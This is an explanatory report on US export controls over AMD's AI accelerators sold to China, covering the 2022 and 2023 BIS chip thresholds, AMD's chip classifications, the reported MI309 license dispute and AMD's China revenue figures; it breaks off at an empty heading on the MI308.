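# AMD and US export controls on AI chips to China, 2022 to 2024

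## AMD's AI chips and the US export license

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is a California company that designs processors, including AI accelerators, which are chips that run the calculations of AI models quickly. In 2022 the US government began requiring AMD to get an export license before shipping its most powerful accelerators to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and applies these export controls.

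The US license requirement first applied to AMD's MI250 and MI250X chips, in 2022. BIS widened its rules in October 2023, and by January 2024 AMD was also listing the new MI300X and MI300A as subject to the requirement. AMD tried to make a weaker chip, the MI309, for Chinese buyers. In *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip*, Lee and Hawkins (2024) reported for Bloomberg that US officials had judged it still too powerful to export without a license. It was unclear at the time whether AMD would apply for one. AMD described its export risks in its quarterly report for the period to September 2022 and in its annual report for 2023, AMD's *Form 10-K* (2024), but did not give a figure for lost AI chip sales in either description.

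### What the chips do and why the US restricts them

Training or running an AI model mostly means multiplying very large tables of numbers. Accelerators do this with thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel (AMD's MI250 has 13,312), whereas a general-purpose processor has a modest number of powerful cores. AMD's accelerators, like Nvidia's, grew out of graphics processors, so the companies and the press still call them GPUs.

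A chip's speed also depends on how many bits each number takes up. Scientists who run long simulations generally want 64 bits, because small rounding errors pile up. AI models can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process much faster. At launch, AMD (2021) listed the MI250X's peak speed as 95.7 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers and 383 trillion with 16-bit ones. The license rules for chips depend mainly on speed with short numbers.

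In *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule*, Kendler (2022), who ran export administration at BIS, gave the government's reasons for the rule. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between military and civilian research and business, so officials do not assume that a chip sold to an internet company will serve only that company. Kendler argued that AI could speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and that it has uses in radar, signals intelligence, jamming, facial-recognition surveillance and disinformation. The US had once tried to keep a relative advantage in such technologies, but it now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". This partly explains why BIS later turned to weaker chips, since even a chip somewhat behind the best one shortens the lead.

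After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under the legal limits. BIS came to believe that these chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In response, BIS rewrote its test in October 2023.

The CSET analysts considered it an open question whether the export controls would hold back China's military use of AI. Early signs gave some reason to doubt it. Tencent and Baidu said they had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep improving their chatbots for another year or two. A former AMD China executive, whose remark to Reuters appears in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. GPU Export Restrictions Hit AMD, China's Tech Giants*, expected Chinese firms to continue the same projects, only more slowly. Slowing them may be enough for a policy that aims to keep the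 largest possible US lead.

### The Instinct line and its buyers

AMD sells its accelerators under the name Instinct. It launched the MI100 on November 16, 2020, for scientific computing and AI, and advertised it as the first GPU to pass 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second (AMD, 2020), a benchmark that matters to the scientific customers AMD wanted to attract.

The MI250X and MI250 followed on November 8, 2021. Each joins two pieces of silicon in one package with 128 gigabytes of memory. The MI250X performs 383 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the MI250 performs 362 trillion. On March 22, 2022, AMD (2022) added the MI210, which has half the MI250's compute units, memory and speed and comes on a card for ordinary servers. Nikkei reported later that year that AMD could still sell the MI210 to China without a license.

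Supercomputer centers were the main customers for this generation. The MI250X powers Frontier, the machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and AMD also named LUMI in Finland, Dardel in Sweden and Adastra in France among its customers. AMD's own comparison with the Nvidia A100, then the standard chip for AI, suggests why. The MI250X was nearly five times as fast on 64-bit arithmetic but less than a quarter faster on 16-bit arithmetic, though these are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach. National laboratories therefore had a much stronger reason to switch to AMD than AI companies did. Tom's Hardware reported in 2022 that AMD did not sell many accelerators and that most of them went into supercomputers in the US and Europe. This is a reporter's judgment, not supported by unit counts, but it is consistent with the customers AMD named.

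AMD changed its focus with its next generation of chips, announced on December 6, 2023. The MI300X is for generative AI, and the MI300A combines an accelerator with ordinary processor cores, according to the company's announcement in AIwire's *AMD Instinct MI300 Series Launch* (2023). This time AMD (2023) listed Microsoft, Meta and Oracle among the adopters. BIS had announced its tighter rules seven weeks earlier, so both chips already required a license for China when they launched.

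### AMD beside Nvidia in China

Nvidia had far more to lose than AMD. In 2022 it warned that the new license requirement might cost it $400 million in data center sales in a single quarter, while AMD said it expected no material effect. Lee and Hawkins write that Nvidia held a large share of China's AI chip market before the controls and that AMD had less of a foothold, but they give no percentages. Nvidia immediately brought out a slower chip for China, while AMD had still not publicly discussed a similar effort by March 2024.

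AMD probably had more sales at stake in 2024 than in 2022, though nobody outside the company can say how much more, so its calm in 2022 is a poor guide to its later position. In 2022 it was selling small numbers of a chip that suited laboratories better than AI firms. By the last quarter of 2023 it was reporting significant demand for its AI accelerators, and a Chinese cloud company might plausibly have bought the MI300X in quantity.

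AMD had already faced US export controls in China in June 2019, when BIS put the company's Chinese joint venture partner, Higon Information Technology (THATIC), and the joint ventures on the Entity List. US exporters need a license to supply organizations on that list.

### How an export license works

The exporter, normally AMD for an Instinct chip, applies to BIS for a license to sell a given product to a given buyer. The requirement applies even though the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces the silicon, because the US claims authority under the Foreign Direct Product Rule over advanced chips that foreign plants make with American technology. A computer containing the chip needs a license too. Since October 2023, AMD has also needed a license to supply a company outside China and the United States if that company's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

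BIS then looks at the buyer and the likely use. According to Kendler, it considers what non-commercial uses the item has, the risk that someone will divert it to a military user, and whether the buyer could get something similar from another country. BIS promised to judge each case on its merits for facilities in China that belong to companies from the US or allied countries. For everyone else it applied a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse a license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it.

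The CSET analysts work through some examples with Nvidia's H100, a chip in the same class as AMD's best:

- BIS would probably refuse an application to send it to China, or to a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba in Saudi Arabia.
- It would probably approve a sale to a subsidiary of the French firm OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia.
- A Tencent subsidiary in Germany would get a case-by-case review.

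A license requirement differs from a ban because the seller can still apply for permission, even if approval is unlikely. The outcome depends on who is buying, so the US government can approve a chip for one customer and refuse it for another in the same country. Lee and Hawkins did not know which Chinese customer wanted the MI309, but wrote that the customer's identity could affect AMD's chances of getting a license.

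Journalists often call the license requirement a "ban", which is nearly accurate for a Chinese-owned data center. The word is misleading, though, because officials can tell AMD that a chip needs a license without AMD having applied for one or BIS having denied it.

AMD warned investors that BIS might not act on a license application in time, and that a license might come with conditions the company could not or would not meet. This uncertainty also hurts AMD, which has to plan shipments months ahead without knowing which ones will be allowed.

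The 2023 rules added a lighter procedure, called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for chips just below the main limits. The seller notifies BIS of a planned shipment to China at least 25 days ahead and waits for an answer. BIS can allow the shipment, forbid it or require a full license application. After BIS signaled in December 2023 that it intended to revise parts of the new rules, AMD thought the MI210 might qualify for this procedure. AMD also said that if it designed a weaker chip below the licensing limits, it had "no assurances" that BIS would agree the chip could be shipped.

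### The main dates

- August 2022: Late in the month BIS sends Nvidia a company-specific notice, a letter telling one company that named products now need a license. AMD confirms receiving a similar one, which covers the MI250 and MI250X.
- October 2022: On October 7 BIS releases a general rule with a new entry in the US control list, 3A090, that defines which advanced chips need a license. The chip controls take effect on October 21.
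- October 2023: On October 17 BIS announces tighter limits and extends the chip controls to 43 more countries. AMD's list of restricted accelerators comes to include the MI300X and MI300A.
- March 2024: Bloomberg reports the exchange between US officials and AMD over the MI309. The date is that of the report; the exchange itself took place at some earlier time.

### Where the evidence comes from

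The published rules and AMD's chip specifications are the most reliable sources. Anyone can compare the chip speed AMD lists with the limits in force at the time and work out whether the chip needed a license. This method fails where BIS acts by private letter or in conversation. In October 2022, when a questioner raised the letters to AMD and Nvidia, Kendler replied that BIS could not comment on whether it had issued any. The method is also of little use for a chip that AMD had not announced, such as the MI309.

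Press reports of private dealings rely largely on unnamed sources. In one case, two such sources told Nikkei about AMD's 2022 notice, and AMD then confirmed to the newspaper that it had received one. Neither AMD nor BIS has confirmed the MI309 story. When Bloomberg asked, AMD had no immediate comment and BIS declined to comment. The sources for that story also described only one side of a conversation at one point in time, before any decision by AMD to apply for a license or drop the chip.

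AMD's accounts do not include a figure for Instinct sales in China, and one cannot be calculated from the segment and country totals. AMD reports revenue by business segment, and its Instinct accelerators are in the Data Center segment with server processors, networking chips and several other products. It also reports revenue by country, but this is based on where the customer is billed, which may not be where the chip is used.

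## What the rules say and which AMD chips they catch

The first restriction on AMD's accelerators came before any published rule. On August 31, 2022, an AMD spokesman said US officials had told the company to stop exporting its top AI chip to China (Nellis, 2022, *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip*, Reuters). New license requirements prevented shipments of the MI250, but AMD believed its older MI100 was unaffected.

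Exporters call a company-specific notice an "is informed" letter. Nobody outside can check what performance limit, if any, BIS used to pick the chips. For about seven weeks, AMD needed a license to send an MI250 to China, but a server maker that already had the chip may not have needed one. In October 2022, a questioner told Kendler that the manufacturers who build AMD's and Nvidia's chips into computers had received no letters, and asked how long they could keep shipping to China. Kendler replied that the last day to ship such computers without a license was October 21, when the chip controls in the new general rule took effect.

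### The October 2022 test

BIS put numbers on the restriction in October. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the new entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and leaving out traffic to its working memory.
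- Its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to 4,800 or more.

BIS later named the second quantity total processing performance (TPP). Multiplying by bit length lets one threshold cover chips that work with numbers of different bit lengths. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or with 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If it can do both, the higher result counts.

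The transfer condition matters for large-scale training because developers spread a big model over many chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. A fast chip with slow links is therefore less useful in a large cluster.

BIS takes both figures from the highest value the maker claims in a manual or brochure, so the test is fairly easy to repeat. BIS leaves out the higher speeds advertised for "sparse" tables, where the chip can skip many entries because they are zero. For the MI250, 362 trillion operations per second times 16 bits is about 5,800. AMD also advertises up to 800 gigabytes per second between the MI250 and other chips, so the chip met both conditions.

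The MI100 reaches about 185 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 2,950. That was below the 4,800 limit, so its transfer rate made no difference. This fits what AMD had said in August, but it does not prove that BIS was already using the same limits then.

The 2022 text defined bit length as the highest bit length of any input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so a strict reader could have doubled their scores. The MI210, with a TPP of about 2,900 on the ordinary reading, would have scored about 5,800. BIS's example of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits suggests that it did not intend the strict reading. Nikkei's report that AMD could still sell the MI210 to China also suggests this, though a slow enough transfer rate would also have kept the chip outside the rule. In 2023 BIS acknowledged that the calculation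 needed clearer instructions, and it now counts only the bit length of the numbers being multiplied.

### Why BIS changed the test in 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the transfer condition in October 2023. BIS attributed the changes to public comments, recent technology and its analysis of how well the first rule had worked in its press release for the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). According to Export Compliance Daily, officials said the revised test would catch the A800 and H800, Nvidia's chips for China.

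Even without that condition, buyers could still have avoided the rule by buying a larger number of smaller chips. AMD's MI250 needed a license for China, but two MI210s with the same combined peak speed did not.

BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimeters. Cutting a chip in half halves both its TPP and its area, so the density stays the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17, 2023, sorts chips into two bands:

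- 3A090.a covers a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if the performance density is 5.92 or more.
- 3A090.b covers a chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 but under 4,800 if the density is at least 1.6 but under 5.92. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if the density is at least 3.2 but under 5.92.

A data center chip in 3A090.a needs a license for China. For one in 3A090.b, the seller can try the lighter NAC notification first.

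The formula in the rule looks slightly different from the 2022 one because it counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. TPP is twice the number of these steps per second, in trillions, times the bit length. Data sheets normally count each step as two operations, so the MI250's 362 trillion operations per second are 181 trillion steps, and its TPP is still about 5,800.

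A data center chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside both bands. Above that, a maker can stay outside only by spreading the computing power over enough silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimeters. The requirement jumps to more than 1,500 at a TPP of 2,400 and rises to about 3,000 just under 4,800. Silicon is expensive, so this is an unattractive way to design a chip.

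Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count toward die area. Non-planar transistors are, in practice, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use at about 16 nanometers and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023), published on December 29, that for chips built from several dies, exporters add up the area of each qualifying logic die, count every level where logic is stacked on logic, and exclude stacked memory. AMD's MI300X is one such chip, with computing dies on top of base dies and memory beside them. Its TPP is far above 4,800, so its performance density does not affect the result, but the counting rules could matter a great deal for a slower chip built from the same parts.

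Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 4,800, which exempts most gaming cards. AMD sells its Instinct accelerators for data centers, so they don't qualify for this exemption.

### NAC notification and the headquarters test

NAC is formally a license exception, which lets a seller ship without a license if it meets certain conditions. The seller needs a written purchase order before shipping anything except commercial samples. It then sends BIS the chip's TPP and performance density, a data sheet, the names of the buyer and end user, the quantity and value, and the expected use. So AMD would have to win a Chinese order before learning whether it could ship the chips.

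BIS said that eligible chips are not guaranteed approval at the end of the 25-day wait, because it also considers the quantity, the end user and the use. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips for the same reason. Each notification can name only one end user, and an approval is valid only for the exporter that applied, so two sellers of the same AMD chip could get different decisions.

In April 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adjusted the notification procedure. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), one notification can cover several shipments of the same chip to the same end user, up to the quantity and value stated in the notification. The 25-day clock stops if government funding lapses or BIS's systems fail for several days. BIS also moved sales that need no notification, such as those to most of the other countries under the chip controls,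 into a separate exception called Advanced Computing Authorized.

BIS said it required licenses for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad because of credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers outside China. The same headquarters test applies to companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applies to the NAC notification, so buying through a subsidiary abroad does not avoid that requirement either. BIS asked for comments on possible further rules for cloud companies that rent out computing time, including a duty to identify their customers.

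### The thresholds applied to AMD's chips

Each TPP figure in the table is AMD's published peak speed for 16-bit numbers, without sparsity, multiplied by 16 and rounded. The results are calculations, not official classifications.

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | October 2022 test | October 2023 test | AMD's January 2024 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI100 | 185 | 2,950 | Not covered | 3A090.b | Not mentioned |
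| MI210 | 181 | 2,900 | Not covered | 3A090.b | Possible NAC notification |
| MI250 | 362 | 5,800 | License | 3A090.a | License |
| MI250X | 383 | 6,100 | License | 3A090.a | Not mentioned |
| MI300A | 981 | 15,700 | Launched later | 3A090.a | License |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 20,900 | Launched later | 3A090.a | License |

Calculating TPP at another bit length does not bring any of the faster chips below the threshold. The MI250X performs 95.7 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which also gives a TPP of about 6,100. The MI300X is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so its TPP stays at 20,900. Mistakenly using the MI300X's sparse speed from AMD's data sheet would give about 41,800.

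Performance density affects the result only for the MI100 and MI210, since the other four chips exceed 4,800 on TPP alone. AMD's announcements do not give a die area for either chip, but each is a single die, and the machines that print chips can expose only about 858 square millimeters at a time. The density of both chips is therefore at least about 3.4, well above the 1.6 at which 3A090.b begins for chips of this speed. To reach 3A090.a, their dies would have to be smaller than about 500 square millimeters. Trade press estimates put both above 700, for a density of around 4, so both chips are very likely in the notification band.

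### How AMD's own lists compare

AMD's filings mostly match the calculations. AMD said in its November quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2022), that new BIS requirements prevented it from shipping the MI250 and MI250X to China and Russia without a license. These are the two chips in the table that the 2022 test catches. AMD did not say whether it meant the August notice or the October rule, but by then the rule would have restricted the same two chips.

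In its annual report of January 2024, AMD gave a longer list of chips that needed a license. It included the MI250, MI300X, MI300A and MI388X accelerators and two Versal FPGAs, the VC2802 and VE2802. FPGAs are chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure after purchase. For two smaller Versal chips, the VC2602 and VE2602, AMD had to file a NAC notification. The controls thus also covered products outside the Instinct line, from a business that AMD had acquired with the chipmaker Xilinx in February 2022.

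The MI250X is missing from AMD's 2024 list, but it was almost certainly still restricted. It is faster than the MI250, which AMD still listed, and its TPP is far over the threshold. The list was part of a warning to investors, so it is safer to read it as a set of examples than as a complete inventory. That may also explain why the MI100 is missing, although its TPP is slightly higher than the MI210's. The MI388X cannot be checked against the formula because AMD did not include it in the December 2023 launch, so it has no launch specifications.

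The MI210 is the only chip for which AMD's account really conflicts with the calculation. By calculation, it was already in 3A090.b when the new rule took effect in November 2023, but AMD wrote in January 2024 that future revisions "may bring" it into the notification requirement. The October rule had left 4A090.b empty, the paragraph meant for computers and electronic assemblies that contain 3A090.b chips. In the December answers on which AMD relied, BIS promised to revise that paragraph and told exporters to assess such products against the NAC requirements in the meantime. The answers did not mention the MI210, and AMD did not say which revision it meant.

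The April 2024 corrections kept the NAC procedure for chips in 3A090.b. By the calculation above, the MI210 falls in that category, so AMD would have had to notify BIS before sending one to China and could have shipped it without a license if BIS raised no objection.

### The January 2026 rule

In a January 2026 rule, BIS relaxed its review of license applications for China but kept the license requirement. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can move data to and from its memory) below a set limit. BIS names AMD's MI325X, a successor to the MI300X, as one of the chips this policy covers.

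The new ceiling is more than four times the 4,800 at which a chip automatically falls into 3A090.a. Even the MI300X, the fastest chip in the table, is just under it at about 20,900. A chip that BIS would normally have refused to license for a Chinese buyer in 2023 can therefore get a case-by-case review if it also meets the memory limit, but AMD still has to apply for a license.

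## The reports of a chip made for China, the MI309

AMD never announced the MI309 or published specifications for it. Almost everything the public knows about the chip comes from one Bloomberg story by Lee and Hawkins, published on March 5, 2024.

### What Bloomberg reported

| Point in the story | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AMD hoped the Commerce Department would let it sell the chip to Chinese customers | Unnamed people |
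| AMD designed the chip to meet the export rules and made it slower than the ones it sells elsewhere | Unnamed people |
| Officials told AMD it was still too powerful and needed a license from BIS | Unnamed people |
| The chip goes by the name MI309 | Unnamed people |
| The US government's account | BIS declined to comment |
| AMD's account | No immediate comment |
| Which Chinese customer wanted the chip | Unknown |
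| Whether AMD was applying for a license | Unknown |

The sources for the main claims asked Bloomberg not to name them because the matter was private. Lee and Hawkins do not say how many sources there were, or whether they worked for AMD, the government or the buyer. The reporters also give no date for the exchange and no figure for the chip's speed, so readers cannot tell what "too powerful" meant in numbers. Air Freight News published another version of the Bloomberg text, *AMD hits US roadblock in selling AI chip tailored for China*, in which officials told AMD the chip was "too powerful to sell without a license". That wording is more exact, because BIS can license a chip of any speed.

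### How other outlets retold the story

Reuters covered the MI309 the same day, in a story BusinessLIVE ran as *US firm hits roadblock selling AI chip tailored for China*. It credited the account to Bloomberg and added only that AMD and the Commerce Department had not answered Reuters' questions. TrendForce, a market research firm, also relied on Bloomberg's sources, so neither report counts as a second source.

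Some headlines went further than Bloomberg's story. Wccftech's *AMD "China-Specific" Instinct MI309 AI GPU Faces Approval Rejection* (2024) and TechNode's *AMD's customized AI chip for Chinese market fails to secure US approval* (2024) both imply that officials had turned AMD down. Bloomberg reported no refusal of a license and did not know whether AMD had applied for one. The South China Morning Post's headline, *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence*, is accurate only because it includes "without licence", which a reader could easily miss.

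TechNode also wrote that officials had raised concerns despite the chip's "compliance with US export regulations", but Bloomberg's sources had said only that AMD designed the chip to comply. It is not publicly known whether it did.

### What AMD said in public

AMD had talked about making a chip for China seven months earlier. On its August 2023 results call, JPMorgan analyst Harlan Sur pointed to unmet Chinese demand for accelerators and asked whether AMD had looked into China-specific versions of the MI250 or MI300. He also suggested that the government might soon lower its performance threshold. According to Statementdog's transcript, *超微半導體 (AMD) 2023 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2023), AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, replied that the company would comply fully with export controls but saw "an opportunity to develop product" for Chinese customers who wanted AI systems. She added that AMD would "continue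 to work in that direction".

techpartner.news' *AMD plans AI chip debut by year-end to compete with Nvidia* reported this as Su considering reduced versions of the MI300 and MI250. In the transcript, though, only Sur mentions those two chips. Su committed AMD to an aim and left the product open, which is probably why Lee and Hawkins could still write in March that AMD had not publicly discussed its efforts to develop a new processor for China.

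In its *Annual report pursuant to Section 13 and 15(d)* (2024), the January filing that listed the restricted chips, AMD warned investors that BIS might not accept a weaker chip as exempt and that a future rule might control such "alternative products". The filing came out five weeks before the Bloomberg story and describes something very close to what Bloomberg reported. But it does not mention the MI309, and companies routinely list risks that have not yet happened, so it can't show that AMD had already heard from officials.

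The nearest thing to a confirmation came the day the story appeared. AMD (2024) had scheduled its chief financial officer, Jean Hu, to speak at a Morgan Stanley conference at 11 a.m. Eastern time, a little over four hours after the story. Ge (2024), in *AMD*, published a translated transcript of the session. Asked about the concern that chips customized for China might not get approval, Hu answers that AMD was shipping the MI210 to China in compliance with the controls and was working with customers to see whether it could offer derivatives of the MI300 there.

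Hu's answer supports the part of the story about AMD wanting to sell a reduced MI300-class chip in China, and suggests that AMD had not given up. It doesn't address what officials had told the company. The translation is more reliable for the gist than for the exact words, since it gives AMD's accelerator revenue for one quarter of 2023 as $4 billion, more than the roughly $3.5 billion Hu forecast for all of 2024.

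Neither Su nor Hu mentioned China or the MI309 in their prepared remarks on AMD's April 30 results call (AMD, 2024). AMD eventually sold a reduced chip, the MI308, in China.

### How much slower the chip had to be

The MI300X has a TPP of about 20,900, so AMD would have had to cut its speed by about 77 percent to get a derivative below 4,800. The chip would normally still have fallen in the notification band. A cut of about 89 percent would have brought it below 2,400, where a chip needs far less silicon to escape both bands.

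AMD may have started from the MI300A instead, which would make the cuts about 69 and 85 percent. Tom's Hardware's *AMD lists mystery MI388X AI GPU in official docs* said it was unclear whether the MI309 was a pure accelerator, a combined chip like the MI300A, or a family with one of each.

Whether the chip needed a full license also depended on how AMD slowed it. Shilov, in *AMD's custom Instinct MI309 GPU for China fails export license test*, suggested that AMD might have lowered the clock speed, switched off some of the computing units or left out some of the chiplets, the small dies from which it assembles the MI300. Either of the first two methods leaves the silicon the same size, so performance density falls along with speed. Leaving out chiplets also shrinks the silicon, so the density could stay high enough to trigger the full license requirement even with a TPP well below 4,800.

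A chip with a total processing performance just under 2,400 performs about 150 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which is slower than the MI210 that AMD was already shipping to China. A buyer might still have preferred it for its memory. Hu told the conference that the MI300X had an advantage in running finished AI models because of the size and speed of its memory. The rules of the time limited neither, so AMD could in principle have reduced the chip's processing speed without changing its memory.

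Nvidia had an easier time with its first chips for China, the A800 and H800, which CSET explains were designed to stay below the transfer-rate limit in the 2022 test. AMD could have tried the same with the MI250 by cutting its transfer rate to just under 600 gigabytes per second without reducing its computing performance. AMD still had that option when Su answered Sur in August 2023, two months before BIS dropped the transfer-rate condition.

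Nvidia then designed three slower chips for the new rule, which TweakTown names as the H20, L20 and L2. The H20's reported peak of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of about 2,370. Its die is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip of that speed enters the notification band. The H20 therefore fell narrowly outside both bands. TrendForce, citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, wrote that Nvidia would start taking orders for the H20 by the end of March 2024, the month Bloomberg reported AMD's difficulty.

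Whether officials treated AMD more harshly than Nvidia depends on the MI309's missing specifications. The published thresholds would explain the objection quite well if the chip's performance was closer to 4,800, but they would not be enough to explain it if the chip was as slow as the H20. Lee and Hawkins also noted that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was still looking into the details of Nvidia's new chips, so Nvidia did not have a settled answer either.

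### How a chip designed to comply could need a license

AMD and BIS may have calculated differently. BIS published its detailed instructions for counting die area only in late December 2023, quite possibly after AMD had settled the main design. If AMD planned to sell the chip in groups, another rule also matters. CSET's analysts explain that exporters must count chips mounted on the same circuit board together, so several slow chips can exceed a threshold that each one stays under on its own.

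AMD and BIS may instead have agreed that the MI309 was in the notification band. AMD would then have filed a NAC notification, and BIS would have replied that this sale needed a full license application. Bloomberg's limited reporting on the buyer fits this route fairly well, because a seller can file only once it has an order, and Lee and Hawkins describe a particular Chinese customer who was trying to buy the chips. But AMD could also have asked officials informally about a design that a customer wanted.

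BIS could also have sent AMD a company-specific notice, as it did for the MI250 in August 2022. Such a notice can require a license for a chip that falls below every published threshold. BIS does not discuss these notices, so its refusal to comment in March 2024 is not evidence either way.

Bloomberg's account fits all of these explanations, and Lee and Hawkins do not choose between them. The notification route requires the fewest assumptions, because an MI300 derivative that AMD had slowed just enough to fall below 4,800 would very likely have needed a notification anyway.

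### The purpose of the rule and its published limits

Raimondo had argued publicly that companies should not design chips up to the edge of the rules. At a defense forum in December 2023, she criticized Nvidia's China-specific chips and said that if a company redesigned a chip around a "particular cut line" and it still enabled AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). She also wanted officials to tell industry the national security goal itself, according to Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*. On this view, officials who objected to the MI309 were doing their job. A year had passed between the first chip rule and the one that covered the A800 and H800, and Chinese companies could buy those chips in the meantime.

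Nvidia replied that it had followed the government's "clear guidelines" in developing compliant products, according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. The argument for the companies is that a threshold is useful only if they can rely on it. Hu put the manufacturing cycle of the MI300 at up to seven months, so AMD has to commit money and scarce production capacity long before it ships anything. If officials can object to a finished chip for reasons outside the published test, AMD has to risk that money and capacity on a guess about what they will accept. AMD's filing raises the same problem more cautiously in its warning about alternative products.

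Raimondo and Nvidia were both talking about Nvidia's chips, three months before the MI309 story. Their disagreement applies fully to AMD only if the MI309 was below all the published thresholds. If the chip was in the notification band, AMD would have had little reason to feel misled, because BIS had already said in writing that it might require a license. The companies would have a much stronger complaint if BIS sent a company-specific notice for a slower chip, although AMD had known since August 2022 that BIS could do so.

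## What AMD's accounts show about sales to China

In August 2022 AMD expected no material effect from the new license requirement and gave no figure, while Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $400 million in one quarter. Nellis reported that AMD's shares fell 2 percent in after-hours trading after Nvidia's warning.

"Material" has a legal meaning in company disclosures. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb of 5 percent, but the Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 that a percentage alone is not enough to decide whether something is material. AMD's statement therefore meant that it expected a loss that was small for a company of its size, and this could be true even if it lost every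 MI250 sale in China.

The two companies had about the same revenue at the time. Nvidia's warning included a revenue forecast of $5.9 billion for the quarter, so $400 million was about 7 percent of it. AMD's revenue in 2022 also averaged $5.9 billion a quarter. A loss as large as Nvidia's would have been hard to call immaterial, so AMD must have expected to lose much less.

### Revenue billed to China

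AMD's annual reports give revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for all products combined. The figures for 2021 to 2023 are from the report for 2023, and those for 2024 are from the report of February 2025.

| Year | AMD's total revenue | Billed to China | Share of total | Change in China from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $16,434 million | $4,096 million | 25% | |
| 2022 | $23,601 million | $5,207 million | 22% | Up 27% |
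| 2023 | $22,680 million | $3,417 million | 15% | Down 34% |
| 2024 | $25,785 million | $6,231 million | 24% | Up 82% |

The fall in 2023, the first full year under the export controls, was much too large for the controls to explain, because AMD had never sold enough accelerators in China to lose that much revenue. Revenue billed to China fell by $1.79 billion, while AMD's worldwide accelerator revenue only reached about $400 million a quarter at the end of that year.

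Weak PC processor sales are a more likely cause of the 2023 fall in AMD's China revenue than lost AI chip sales. AMD's worldwide revenue from PC chips fell 25 percent in 2023, as computer makers used up chips they had bought earlier, and rose by about half in 2024. Its revenue from China also fell in 2023 and recovered in 2024. Nobody outside the company can work out how much of the fall in China came from PCs, but a large loss of AI chip sales is not needed to explain it.

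The timing of the changes in revenue doesn't fit the controls well either. BIS's tighter limits took effect only about six weeks before AMD's 2023 financial year ended. For most of that year, the MI250 and MI250X were the only Instinct chips AMD sold that needed a license. The tighter limits applied throughout 2024, but revenue billed to China rose to its highest level in the table.

AMD bought Xilinx in February 2022 and counted its sales from then on, so part of that year's increase in sales to China probably came from Xilinx's existing customers there.

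AMD's revenue figures for China are also hard to interpret because they are based on the billing location of its direct customers, which are often manufacturers or distributors. If a Taiwanese company buys accelerators, builds them into servers and sells those to a Chinese cloud company, the revenue appears under Taiwan. If a factory in China buys laptop processors and ships the finished laptops to Germany, the revenue appears under China. The first case understates sales to Chinese users and the second overstates them, and AMD does not publish the data needed to correct for either.

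### How Instinct became a large business

AMD did not regularly report Instinct revenue before the MI300. It started in October 2023, when Su forecast about $400 million for the fourth quarter and more than $2 billion for 2024. She raised the 2024 forecast several times over the following year. AMD's 2024 revenue from data center AI chips was more than $5 billion, about a fifth of the company's total revenue and roughly 40 percent of its Data Center segment's.

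Most of this growth probably came from outside China. AMD attributed very strong demand in 2024 to large cloud companies and server makers deploying the MI300X, which AMD could not ship to China without a license.

As AMD's accelerator sales grew, so did the revenue it could lose to a restriction. If Chinese customers had bought the same share of AMD's accelerators as of its products overall, 24 percent in 2024, they would have accounted for about $1.2 billion of the $5 billion in accelerator revenue. The same share of Instinct sales in 2022 would have been small, because AMD's accelerators then went mainly to a few supercomputer centers in the US and Europe. AMD's lack of concern in August 2022 is therefore consistent with a large loss later.

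AMD could sometimes replace a blocked sale to China with a sale elsewhere. While demand for the MI300X exceeded supply, AMD could sell other buyers the chips it might otherwise have sent to China. The controls would then have changed who got the chips without reducing AMD's revenue much. AMD could not do the same with a chip it had made slower for the Chinese market, because customers elsewhere can buy the full version.

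### The MI308 and the license requirement of April 2025

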